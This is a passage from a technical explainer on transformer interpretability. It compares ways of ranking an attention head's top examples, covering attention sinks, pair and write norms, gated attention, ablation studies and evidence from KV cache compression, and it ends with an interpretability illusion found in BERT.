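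*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports, however, that sinks can remain when a different arrangement of normalization suppresses massive activations. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) suggests that sinks also help cause massive activations. Because so many positions attend to the first token, it receives unusually large gradients during training. Normalization shrinks the gradient of a long vector, so a massive activation at the first token reduces these gradients.

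### A head that is dormant on Wikipedia and active on code

Guo and colleagues then looked for a head in a real language model that is idle in some texts and active in others, and found one in Llama-2-7B, L16H25 (layer 16, head 25, counting from zero). In samples of Wikipedia articles, the head's attention went mainly to the sink, while in samples of code from GitHub it attended to other tokens.

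Guo and colleagues also set the head's output to zero. The model's loss rose substantially on code but hardly changed on Wikipedia, so this head is idle when it attends heavily to the sink. However, this case is unusually clear, because they saw similar switching in many heads and chose this one for how easily they could state when it is active.

For L16H25, ranking by raw attention weight would probably fill the top of the list with Wikipedia passages, and a reader would conclude that the head attends to the start of the text. Ranking by pair norm or write norm should put code first, and the results of the zeroing test suggest that ranking by the effect of ablation should too.

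The numbers below are invented and illustrate the difference for a similar head. Sink tokens have transformed values of length 0.05, other tokens have transformed values of length 1, and all the terms are at right angles to each other.

- **Position A**, in prose, gives 0.97 of its attention to the first token and 0.03 to a word.
- **Position B**, also in prose, gives 0.50 to the first token, 0.47 to an early full stop that is also a sink, and 0.03 to a word.
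- **Position C**, in code, gives 0.60 to the first token and 0.40 to an earlier variable name.

| Position | Largest attention weight | Largest weight without the first token | Largest pair norm | Write norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.97** | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.50 | **0.47** | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | **0.40** | **0.40** |

Leaving out the first token moves A out of first place, but B then ranks first because of its second sink. Only ranking by the norms puts C first.

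### Sinks after the first token

Position B is realistic. An appendix to *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* compares attention patterns in the last eight layers of several models:

| Model | Where the sink is |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | First token |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First token |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usually the second token |
| Llama-2-7B | Two tokens, which share the attention |
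| OLMo-2-7B | Two tokens, the second in a different place from Llama-2-7B's |

These patterns all come from one multiple-choice question about Python, so each model's sinks may be elsewhere in other text. But they are enough to show that a rule for excluding sinks in one model can fail in another, even within the same family. HeadVis, for example, leaves out the first token when it ranks passages. In Qwen2.5-7B, that rule would keep the second token, which any later position can attend to. If a head has a strong sink there, nearly every passage could score close to 1.

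A fixed list of sink positions for each model wouldn't solve this, because some sinks, such as full stops, appear at positions that depend on the text. Cunningham and Muça Cirone instead detect sinks automatically, treating a token as a sink if its cosine similarity with the start token is above 0.95. That should work for sinks that form in the same way as the one at the start token. But *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* describes a different kind in 11 families of models. These sinks arise mainly in the middle layers, last for a varying number of layers and draw less attention, so a test of similarity to the start token may miss them.

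If the test for a sink is a threshold on the attention a token receives, the same head can count as having a sink on a short text but not on a long one. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* used such a threshold to count heads with a first-token sink in an OLMo-2 model. The count fell as the text grew longer, because each position had more tokens to attend to.

As noted earlier, the pair norm lowers the score of any sink with a short transformed value, so nobody has to identify the sinks first. The write norm also handles attention split between several sinks, since an average of short vectors is short. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, a score based on average output length flagged three heads with quite different patterns as inactive. One attended to the first token, one to the second, and one to two sinks. (How well such scores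 predict the effect of removing a head is a separate question.)

Norms are also more selective than a rule that excludes every sink. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. An exclusion rule would hide such a sink, which a norm would rank near the top.

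### Sinks that carry information

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, argue that some sinks label parts of a text through a mechanism they call "catch, tag, and release". A sink draws attention from a group of tokens, and the head adds the same vector to each of them. This vector acts as a tag that later layers can use to identify which tokens belong together.

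Their theoretical example is a two-layer model that has to average the numbers after a separator placed somewhere in the middle of a list. In the first layer, those numbers attend almost exclusively to the separator, and the head tags them by adding a large amount to one entry of their vectors. The numbers before the separator can't attend to it, so they aren't tagged. In the second layer, the last token attends evenly to the tagged numbers and not to the others, which gives the right average.

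The first head in this example does essential work, even though its attention pattern looks like that of an idle head. All three scores would rank its sink examples highly because the attention weight is near 1 and the transformed value vector has a large norm. A researcher who removed those examples would miss the head's main function.

Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in Phi-3 Medium, a language model from Microsoft. One head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its output fell into two groups depending on which sink a token attended to. A similar grouping was still visible in layer 17, so the information was available to later layers, but this doesn't show that they used it.

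To test whether the mechanism matters, they compared ways of removing half the model's weights. A method that preserved certain simple patterns in the weight matrices also preserved the sinks, while two other methods lost some of the sinks. The three compressed models did about equally well on questions with no worked examples in the prompt, but as examples were added, the model that kept its sinks began to do better than the other two. This would fit with sinks helping the model keep examples apart. But the compression methods differ in other ways, so this is fairly weak evidence.

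Zhang and colleagues suggest that the no-operation hypothesis describes the sink at the first token, while tagging describes later sinks that depend on the text. *Attention Sinks*, the conference version of their paper, makes a similar distinction between the first token and punctuation. However, the full stop in Guo and colleagues' OLMo example was a later sink that depended on the text, and its value vectors still became very short. So the length of the transformed value is better evidence of what a sink is doing than the sink's position.

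Fesser and colleagues draw this distinction in image models. They call a sink "NOP" if its value is close to zero, and "broadcast" if its value has an ordinary length and the head adds roughly the same vector at every position. DINOv2-G, a large image model, had both kinds. The NOP sinks were mostly in early and middle layers, with values less than a fifth of the usual length, and the broadcast sinks were mostly in deeper layers.

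Changing the sinks tests the distinction between no-operation (NOP) sinks and broadcast sinks. Setting a NOP sink's value to zero had little effect on the model's final representations, but preventing heads from attending to it had a much larger effect. The no-operation hypothesis predicts this, because the attention then has to go to tokens that do contribute to the head's output. For broadcast sinks, both changes had a large effect. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with its value from another image had much less effect, so the sink seems to supply a largely fixed vector rather than details of the image.

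Even a short sink vector can matter when many heads use it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vectors in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the model's text predictions got worse as the vectors shrank. They attribute this to the direction of the sink's vector. Ordinary tokens' transformed values tend to point slightly the same way (an average cosine of about 0.2), so many small attention weights can add up to an unwanted drift. The sink's vector points slightly the opposite way (about −0.2) and cancels some of that drift. Mudarisov and colleagues also found that sinks' value vectors point slightly away from those of other tokens.

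If this is right, a head's output is shortest when some of the attention goes to tokens other than the sink. Suppose the sink's vector has length 0.5, the other tokens' average has length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.2. The output has length 0.5 when the sink gets all the attention, but only 0.41 when it gets 0.76. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a minimum like this in a real head. The minimum doesn't by itself prove that the sink opposes the other tokens, because the output would still be shortest at a sink weight of 0.8 if the two vectors were at right angles.

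Shrinking the vectors in 29 layers at once may also have done damage because the model had adapted to receiving a nearly constant vector from many heads, even if that vector served only as a fixed adjustment. The result shows that these small writes matter together, which is compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that removing one dormant head makes almost no difference.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studies models that handle sound and video as well as text. Setting the largest dimension of the sinks' keys to zero reduced attention to the sinks and lowered performance on two benchmarks. The models therefore depend on being able to attend to sinks, but they could do so whether or not the sinks' values carry anything.

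Sink examples are therefore worth setting aside rather than deleting. If the transformed values are short, the examples show when the head is idle, which can help explain what it does. It would be hard to learn that L16H25 specializes in code without seeing that it does nothing on Wikipedia. If the values are long, the next step is to check whether the head's output varies. A head that always adds the same vector may be supplying a constant, while a head with two sinks may be sorting tokens into groups. Subtracting the head's average output removes the constant but preserves the grouping. If half the positions get tag t₁ and half get t₂, the differences from the average are (t₁ − t₂)/2 and its opposite.

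### Learned sinks in the softmax

Some newer models give heads a way to do nothing without using a token as a sink. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of models with downloadable weights, each head has one extra learned number in its softmax. MIT HAN Lab, whose research OpenAI credits for the idea, explains that this allows a head to pay no attention to any token. If s_ij is the raw score for a pair and b is the learned number, the attention weight becomes

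a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_ik))

The extra term takes a share of the attention, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. The term has no value vector, so its share adds nothing to the head's output.

Adding a term e^b to the softmax's denominator makes attention weight a better guide to whether the head is active. Suppose two tokens have raw scores of 2 and 0 at one position, and −4 and −6 at another. An ordinary softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12 at both positions, because it depends only on the differences between scores. With b = 2, the weights are 0.47 and 0.06 at the first position, but only about 0.002 and 0.0003 at the second. Ranking by attention weight would put the first position well ahead.

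The total weight on real tokens also shows how much of its attention the head used at each position. Software written for older models may rescale the weights to sum to 1, which hides this information. In the example above, rescaling would make the two positions look identical again.

The formulas for the pair norm and write norm stay the same, because the learned sink contributes nothing to either. In models with value biases, however, the contribution of the constant vector b_V W_O now varies between writes, because the head multiplies it by the total weight on real tokens. A learned sink also doesn't rule out tagging. A head could still attend heavily to a separator if the separator's value were useful, so high-weight examples at punctuation still need checking.

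### Gates after attention

Another design puts a gate on the head's output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 variants and got the best results by placing the gate after the head has averaged its value vectors but before the output matrix:

w_i = (g_i ⊙ Σ_j a_ij v_j) W_O

The model computes the gate g_i from the residual stream at the query position. The gate can be a single number between 0 and 1 for the whole head, or one such number for each dimension of the head's value vectors. Alibaba has since used this kind of gate in Qwen models.

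The experiments also provide some of the best evidence for the no-operation hypothesis. If heads use sinks because they can't switch themselves off, a good enough switch should make the sinks disappear. Qiu and colleagues trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different gates and measured how much attention went to the first token:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token |
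|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| One number per dimension, separate for each head | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| One number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% |
| One number per dimension, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| Same values for every text | 0.335 | 36.4% |
| Separate for each head, but never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

The sink almost disappeared when each head could close its own gate at particular positions. It remained when the heads shared a gate, when the gate didn't depend on the text, or when it couldn't close more than halfway. The last comparison is especially informative because that gate was otherwise the same as the most effective one.

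When a gate scales the head's output, the attention weight no longer shows how much of that output remains. Suppose the transformed values have length 1 and there is one gate value per head. A position with an attention weight of 0.9 and a gate of 0.02 contributes a term of length 0.018, while a position with a weight of 0.5 and a gate of 0.8 contributes one of length 0.4. Ranking by attention weight puts the first position higher, although its term is less than a twentieth as long.

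This may be harder to spot than an ordinary sink. When the gate is nearly closed, the attention weights have almost no effect on the model's output, so training does little to shape them. A head could attend strongly to a meaningful word while its gate blocks nearly all the information from that word. Excluding sink tokens wouldn't remove such an example, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

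The norms still work if they include the gate. With one gate value per head, the pair norm becomes g_i a_ij‖f(x_j)‖. With one value per dimension, it becomes a_ij‖(g_i ⊙ v_j) W_O‖, which a researcher has to compute separately for each pair because the gate changes with the query position. The write norm is simpler, as long as the software records the head's output after the gate. If it records the averaged value vectors before the gate, the write norm will be wrong because, like the attention weight, it leaves out the gate's effect.

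Gates may also change what the remaining sinks do. When Fesser and colleagues trained an image model with gates, NOP sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. If language models behave similarly, heavy attention to a sink in a gated model would be more likely to mean the head is adding something.

In Elhage and colleagues' example, an ordinary head that promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A gate with one value per dimension loosens this limit. When the query token is "in", the gate can let through the part of the head's output that promotes "mind" and block the part that promotes "bay". Two examples with the same attention weight on the same token can then have writes that point in different directions.

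## Which score predicts what happens when a head is removed?

A head that attends heavily to a sink may be idle, but its attention pattern alone can't show whether it is. A more direct check is to remove the head and see whether the model gets worse. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for many heads at once in *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. A later, expanded version of the paper, renamed *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compares 12 scores on 14 models.

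### Twelve scores on fourteen models

The scores come from six measurements of a head on a given text:

- the average attention weight on the first token
- the average entropy of the head's attention
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all the value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of the head's output over all tokens

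Each measurement gives two scores, the raw value and that value divided by the average for all heads in the layer. A head counts as inactive if its first-token attention is above a threshold or one of the other scores is below its threshold.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested the scores on the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of MMLU. For each question, they scored every head, set the outputs of the inactive heads to zero and recorded the model's answer. The removed heads could therefore differ between questions. They repeated this with seven thresholds per score, removing up to 30% of the heads, and calculated how many heads they could remove using each score while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

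When heads were selected by first-token attention, an average of 4.61% of a model's heads could be removed, compared with 12.18% when they were selected by the best other score for each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the figures were about 88 and 175 heads.

The average output length divided by the layer average (the "relative output length") came first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. First-token attention came first in three, by margins of 0.07 to 1.17 percentage points. On a second ranking, which uses the whole accuracy curve instead of the point where accuracy has dropped by 1%, first-token attention came first in only two.

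The results were similar on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to:

| Benchmark | Heads removed using first-token attention | Heads removed using the best other score | Models where relative output length came first | Models where first-token attention came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.61% | 12.18% | 8 | 3 |
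| PIQA | 10.01% | 21.38% | 5 | 3 |
| WinoGrande | 6.90% | 14.45% | 7 | 2 |

First-token attention wasn't the best score on all three benchmarks for any model. But results for single models are erratic, so the averages are more trustworthy. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, using first-token attention to choose heads allowed 1.01% of them to be removed on MMLU but 31.30% on PIQA.

The scores also picked different heads. Apart from the version of first-token attention divided by the layer average, no score shared more than 19% of its picks with first-token attention. Two scores that each picked 15% of the heads at random would share about 15%. Choosing heads by output length instead of first-token attention therefore changes most of the list.

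### Where the advantage comes from

The gap between 4.61% and 12.18% overstates the advantage of any one score, because it compares first-token attention with the best of 11 alternatives, chosen separately for each model on the same questions. A fairer comparison uses one alternative, relative output length, for every model. Its results are published for nine of the 14 models, the eight where it came first and Qwen2.5-3B. Even if no heads could be removed using this score in the other five, its average over all 14 would be 8.8%. The average can't be more than 12.1%, because in those five models the score did no better than the best alternative. With this score alone, at least 4.2 points of the 7.6-point gap would therefore remain.

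The comparison also depends on which models are included. Four of the 14 are OLMo-2-7B at successive stages of training, and first-token attention did especially badly on them (1.4% on average, against 16.9% for the best other score). Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changes a model's scores, so these four results are not independent. Among the eight models without fine-tuning, the averages are 6.3% and 10.2%, and first-token attention and relative output length each come first in three. Output size still does better overall, but the count of eight models to three overstates its advantage.

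Much of the remaining advantage depends on where a model's sinks are. The first version of the paper compared first-token attention with relative output length alone, so it doesn't have the best-of-11 problem. It averaged accuracy over MMLU, WinoGrande and two other multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the shares of heads that each score could remove with a loss of at most 1%:

| Model | Is the first token the main sink? | First-token attention | Relative output length |
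|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 17.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | No, or only in part | 10.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No, or only in part | 2.1% | 16.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | No, or only in part | 7.4% | 25.6% |

The size of the head's output was ahead by an average of 1.5 points in the first three models and 13.2 points in the others. Attention weight found inactive heads nearly as well when the sink was at the first token.

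That doesn't explain everything, since output length was 8.6 points ahead on MMLU in the expanded study even in Llama-3.1-8B. Prompt length may be part of the reason, because first-token attention tends to fall as texts get longer. An MMLU prompt with five worked examples runs to about 3,000 tokens, whereas the multiple-choice prompts in the first version had no worked examples.

The threshold for relative output length also varied less between benchmarks than the threshold for first-token attention. To mark 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a first-token attention threshold of 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA. A head that gives the first token 8% of its attention hardly has a sink there. For relative output length, the thresholds were 0.457 and 0.435, so one setting would have worked about equally well on both benchmarks.

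Entropy is another score that depends only on attention weights, and unlike first-token attention, it doesn't assume a sink position. It never came first in any model on any of the three benchmarks. This isn't surprising, because low entropy means only that attention is concentrated. A head that always attends to the previous token has low entropy, and it may be essential.

Multiple-choice questions are a fairly easy test because the model only has to give one answer. In a long solution, removing the wrong head can cause an error that spoils everything after it. The first version of the paper therefore included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require written solutions. Choosing heads by relative output length made it possible to remove 26.8% of them in Llama-3.1-8B, 16.0% in OLMo-2-7B and 19.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. With first-token attention, the figures for the same models were 16.8%,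 0% and 0%.

### Does the output matrix change the result?

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured each head's output before the output matrix W_O, partly so that cancellation between heads would not affect a single head's score. The write norm is instead the length of the head's output after W_O.

Cancellation is not a strong reason to stop before W_O. If two heads cancel in the stream, both will look active on either measurement, because each length is calculated for one head at a time. The practical question is whether the choice changes which heads a researcher can safely remove. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues checked this in three models on MMLU:

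| Score | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token attention | 1.01% | 5.67% | 1.25% | 2.64% |
| Relative output length before W_O | 10.97% | 7.29% | 7.54% | 8.60% |
| Relative output length after W_O | 9.88% | 5.95% | 9.04% | 8.29% |

The two versions of output length perform similarly on average, and neither is consistently better, so the choice between them matters little for finding inactive heads. One likely reason is that an output close to zero usually stays close to zero after multiplication by W_O.

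A head's top examples all have long outputs, so W_O can still change their order by stretching some outputs more than others. The three-model test can't measure how often this happens within a head, so it gives no reason to prefer the output's length before W_O when ranking examples.

### Other ways to remove a head

Setting a head's output to zero is the simplest form of ablation. Researchers also replace the output with its average over a dataset (mean ablation) or with the head's output on another text (resampling ablation). *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) adds "peak ablation", which uses the most common value instead of the average.

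Pochinkov and colleagues compared ablation methods on randomly chosen entries of the heads' output vectors rather than on whole heads. Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time before ablation. With half the entries ablated, its accuracy was 51.3% for peak ablation, 49.7% for mean ablation and 48.0% for zeroing. Three kinds of resampling reduced it to between 17.9% and 27.0%. The replacement values for resampling came from random or generated text, and inserting values that made no sense in context may have caused much of this damage, rather than the loss of what the heads had supplied.

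The form of ablation also affects which score is likely to predict its effect. Zeroing changes the residual stream by a vector whose length is the write norm, ‖w_i‖. For mean ablation, the length is the mean-subtracted norm, ‖w_i − w̄‖, where w̄ is the head's average write. Resampling replaces w_i with a write w′ from a random position in the dataset, and the average squared change is

E‖w′ − w_i‖² = ‖w_i − w̄‖² + σ²

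where σ² is the average squared distance of the head's writes from their mean. Since σ² is the same for every position, resampling gives the same order as mean ablation.

A test that uses zeroing favours the write norm to some extent by design. If a head adds the same long vector everywhere, zeroing it could do a lot of damage, but mean ablation would change nothing. Mean ablation is usually the more relevant test for studying how a head responds to different texts, and the mean-subtracted norm is the more natural score to try. The inactive-heads results come from zeroing, so they don't show whether that score would do better.

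### From inactive heads to top examples

Finding inactive heads is a different task from choosing a head's examples. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared the lengths of different heads' outputs on each text and looked for the smallest. Someone choosing examples compares the lengths of one head's outputs across texts and looks for the largest. A head with small outputs on every text makes output length look good in the first task, because removing that head is always safe, but this doesn't help someone choose which of its texts to read.

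Small and large outputs also provide different kinds of evidence. Suppose the rest of the model never magnifies a change in the residual stream by more than some factor L. Then the change in the model's final output satisfies

change ≤ L‖w_i‖

A head output close to zero must have a small effect, but a large output can also have a small effect, because the effect depends on the output's direction as well as its size. Output size could therefore be very reliable for finding inactive heads and still rank the active examples poorly.

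Accuracy on MMLU is also an insensitive measure of effect, because removing heads can change the model's probabilities considerably without changing which of the four answers is most likely. McDougall and colleagues avoided both problems by ranking examples by the effect of ablation.

The 12 scores also don't include the pair norm. Some use attention weights and others use value lengths, but none multiplies the two for each pair of tokens. The best place to look for evidence about that product is research on compressing the KV cache.

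### Dropping tokens from the cache

Some methods save memory by discarding tokens from the KV cache, the model's store of earlier keys and values. They often use attention weight to decide which tokens to keep. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) modified two such methods in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*. They multiplied each token's attention by the size of its value vector, measured before W_O as the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

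Two 7-billion-parameter models were tested on 16 long-text tasks with half of the cache kept. In LLaMA2-7B-chat, including the value vector improved results on 12 tasks with one method and 13 with the other. In Vicuna-v1.5-7B, it improved results on 12 and 14 tasks, respectively. Most of the differences were small, but with one method Vicuna's score on a set of trivia questions rose from 79.1 to 86.6, about the same as with the full cache.

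*SelKV* (2026) still scores tokens by the product, and *DepthKV* (2026) defines versions of its score with and without the value vector.

However, Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe had to make an exception for sinks. The new score could otherwise have discarded them, because their value vectors are so short, and deleting a sink damages the model. The researchers therefore always kept the first 20 tokens in LLaMA2 and the first 40 in Vicuna, whatever their scores, but not in the versions that used attention alone. Some of the improvement may have come from that difference.

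### Deleting a token or zeroing its value

When a method deletes token j from the cache, softmax shares that token's attention among the remaining tokens. *DropKV* and *PeekKV* (2026) both derive the exact change in a head's output. In terms of the write and the transformed values, it is

new write − w_i = a_ij / (1 − a_ij) × (w_i − f(x_j))

Setting the token's transformed value to zero, by contrast, leaves the other weights unchanged, so the write changes by a_ij f(x_j), whose length is the pair norm.

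The difference is greatest for sinks. In this invented example, a sink has a transformed value of zero, and two words have transformed values of length 1 at right angles to each other:

| Token | Attention weight | Pair norm (change from zeroing the value) | Change from deleting the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | **0.90** | 0 | **0.65** |
| Word A | 0.06 | **0.06** | 0.06 |
| Word B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

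Deleting the sink makes the head's output vector ten times as long, because the two words then share all the attention. Attention weight correctly predicts that this deletion will have the largest effect, but the pair norm ranks it last. Deleting either of the two words has almost the same effect as zeroing it.

A cache compression method needs to predict the effect of deleting a token, so it has to keep sinks. But a person reading a head's top examples usually wants to know what each token supplied, and the pair norm correctly shows that the sink supplied nothing. Evidence from cache compression is therefore more relevant to ranking ordinary tokens than to ranking sinks.

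The same distinction could explain some negative results. *KVCompose* (2025) reports multiplying attention weights by the length of the value vector, both before and after W_O. This helped modestly in some tests on Qwen models but gave clearly worse results in Llama-3.1-8B, so the final method used attention alone. If the product made the method discard sinks in Llama, the poor results would be weak evidence of how well the product ranks other tokens.

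### Value length compared with other corrections

Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *CriticalKV*, use the pair norm in a way that also protects sinks. They prove a limit on how much a head's output can change when only some tokens stay in the cache. If the kept tokens have a total attention weight of σ, the change is at most

C − (2 − 1/σ) × (sum of the kept tokens' pair norms)

where C is the sum of the pair norms for all tokens. (Here they measure length by adding up the absolute values of a vector's entries.) When σ is more than one half, keeping tokens with larger pair norms lowers the limit. When σ is less than one half, the sign reverses and the argument fails.

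For this reason, Feng and colleagues choose half of the tokens by attention weight alone, which was enough to bring σ above one half in over 99% of heads. They choose the other half by pair norm, measured after W_O. With 20% of the cache kept, this method changed the output less than choosing by attention weight alone in 92% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 86% in Mistral-7B.

The model's answers improved as well. With 40% of the cache, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.9 on the long-context benchmark RULER using SnapKV, an attention-based method, and 76.9 with the pair norm added. It scored 91.1 with the full cache.

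A later comparison is less favourable to value length. *DropKV* includes RULER results for SnapKV, for the method from Feng and colleagues and for its own distance-based score. The texts were 128,000 tokens long, and each method kept 5% of the cache:

| Model | Attention alone | Attention and value length | Attention and distance from the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6 | 78.7 | **82.0** |
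| Qwen2.5-7B, long-context version | 76.7 | 77.4 | **83.8** |
| Mistral-7B, long-context version | 77.7 | 78.1 | **85.4** |

In these tests, value length changed the results by less than one point either way. The conditions differed from those in the earlier study, where the models kept more of the cache and compressed the text before seeing the question. Even so, the large gains Feng and colleagues found don't seem to hold in every setting.

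Distance works better for deletion because it identifies redundant tokens. Suppose a name appears ten times, each mention gets 0.1 of the attention, and all ten have the same transformed value. The head's output then equals that value, so each mention's distance from the output is zero, and deleting any one of them changes nothing. But a reader needs to see the name to understand the head, so a score that works well for saving memory would hide the pairs that explain the head's output.

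Other research suggests that estimating the effect on predictions helps more than switching from attention to output size. In *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, taking values into account raised the rank correlation with the actual change in predictions only from 0.45 to 0.53. A score that estimated how removing each token would change the output logits reached 0.67, and one that considered all the removals together reached 0.77. Both of these estimates are approximate because they ignore how later layers respond to the change.

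A method that uses only queries and keys can also do well. In *RCSTAT*, Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) aim to keep the change in each head's output small, but they score tokens by the raw attention scores before softmax. They report output quality 15–40% better than earlier methods, with slightly more compression. Their method also lets each head discard a different number of tokens, so the raw scores may not account for all of the improvement.

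The cache results modestly support choosing examples by the pair norm rather than attention weight, mainly among tokens that aren't sinks. But cache methods usually combine a token's scores over many query positions and compare tokens within one text, while a list of top examples compares single pairs or positions across many texts. A connection that is strong at only one position could easily disappear in a cache method's combined score.

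To test this directly, researchers could collect a head's top 100 positions by each score and ablate the head at only those positions. They could then compare the average change in the model's predictions for each set with the change at 100 random positions. They would need to repeat this for many heads and use both zeroing and mean ablation, because the two methods could give opposite results for a head whose output has a large constant part. None of the studies above includes this test.

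## How the choice of score shapes the explanation of a head

A list of top examples contains the highest-scoring cases in the searched text. If ten of them share a pattern, a reader can conclude that the pattern produces high scores for that head in that text, but not that it accounts for most of what the head does or that the head responds to every case of it. Luger and colleagues encountered both limits with two middle-layer heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. A different score would have helped with only some of their difficulties.

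### The answer-selection head

Earlier work had tied one of the two heads to multiple-choice questions. When the model is about to answer, this head attends to the correct option and copies its label. But no multiple-choice questions were among its top examples by attention weight.

Rarity alone could explain this. Suppose one passage in a thousand contains a multiple-choice question, and these passages are no more likely than others to score highly. A list of 100 then has only about a 10% chance of including one. Ranking by write norm would help only if the head wrote unusually long vectors when selecting an answer. Collecting multiple-choice questions and ranking them separately is more reliable.

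The top-ranked examples gave only a vague sense of what the head was doing. Luger and colleagues then plotted the vectors for the token pairs with the highest pair norms. The plot showed one continuous cloud, whereas the same kind of plot for the line-width head had shown three clusters. Selecting by pair norm therefore didn't reveal separate behaviours, although passages selected that way might still have been easier to read.

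They learned more from the breakdown into feature pairs that had explained the rhyme head. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls this breakdown QK attribution. In a multiple-choice question, a "correct answer" feature at the key position interacted with an "about to answer" feature at the query position. Examples of sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers had the same structure but used different features. The features that mark relevant content are nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together.

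Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general behaviour, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on every passage.

### The same-set suppression head

The second head mostly attends between places, people and teams. In one passage, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This suggested that the head does not attend between items that belong together.

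To test the idea, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as being in one country, when one of them is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's vectors fit this result. With the averages subtracted, a country's query vector had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities.

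Real text was harder to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The two tokens have no visible connection, but an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambia-related features at the position of "a". The same-set head was responding to those features.

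When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08, and with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. This supports the idea that the head avoids matches, but 0.27 is far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries probably isn't the whole explanation.

The pair norm would have shown how much the head moved from "a". If the amount was small, the puzzling example would have ranked lower, and the reader might never have seen it. If it was large, the reader would still have seen an unrelated "a". All three scores identify positions in a text but not the features at those positions.

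A different score wouldn't make the suppression easier to see, either. The evidence is the low weight from "Nets" to "Kidd", and a list of the highest-scoring pairs would leave that pair out. The norms can remove idle sink examples and separate examples with nearly equal attention weights, but a reader needs contrasting cases to see what a head avoids.

### An interpretability illusion

Even a list of top examples with an obvious pattern can mislead, because the pattern may depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. Those from novels described people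 handling objects, such as someone taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without telling them whether the set was random:

| How they chose the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 80% |
| Highest score along a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

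Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions, which are random mixtures of neurons, produced lists of top examples that looked as meaningful as those for real neurons. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that someone has found a meaningful part of the model.

They suggest three causes. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences at the extremes differ between datasets. Finally, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

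Some patterns held more widely. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. This happened for 23–30% of the combinations of neuron and word within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets.

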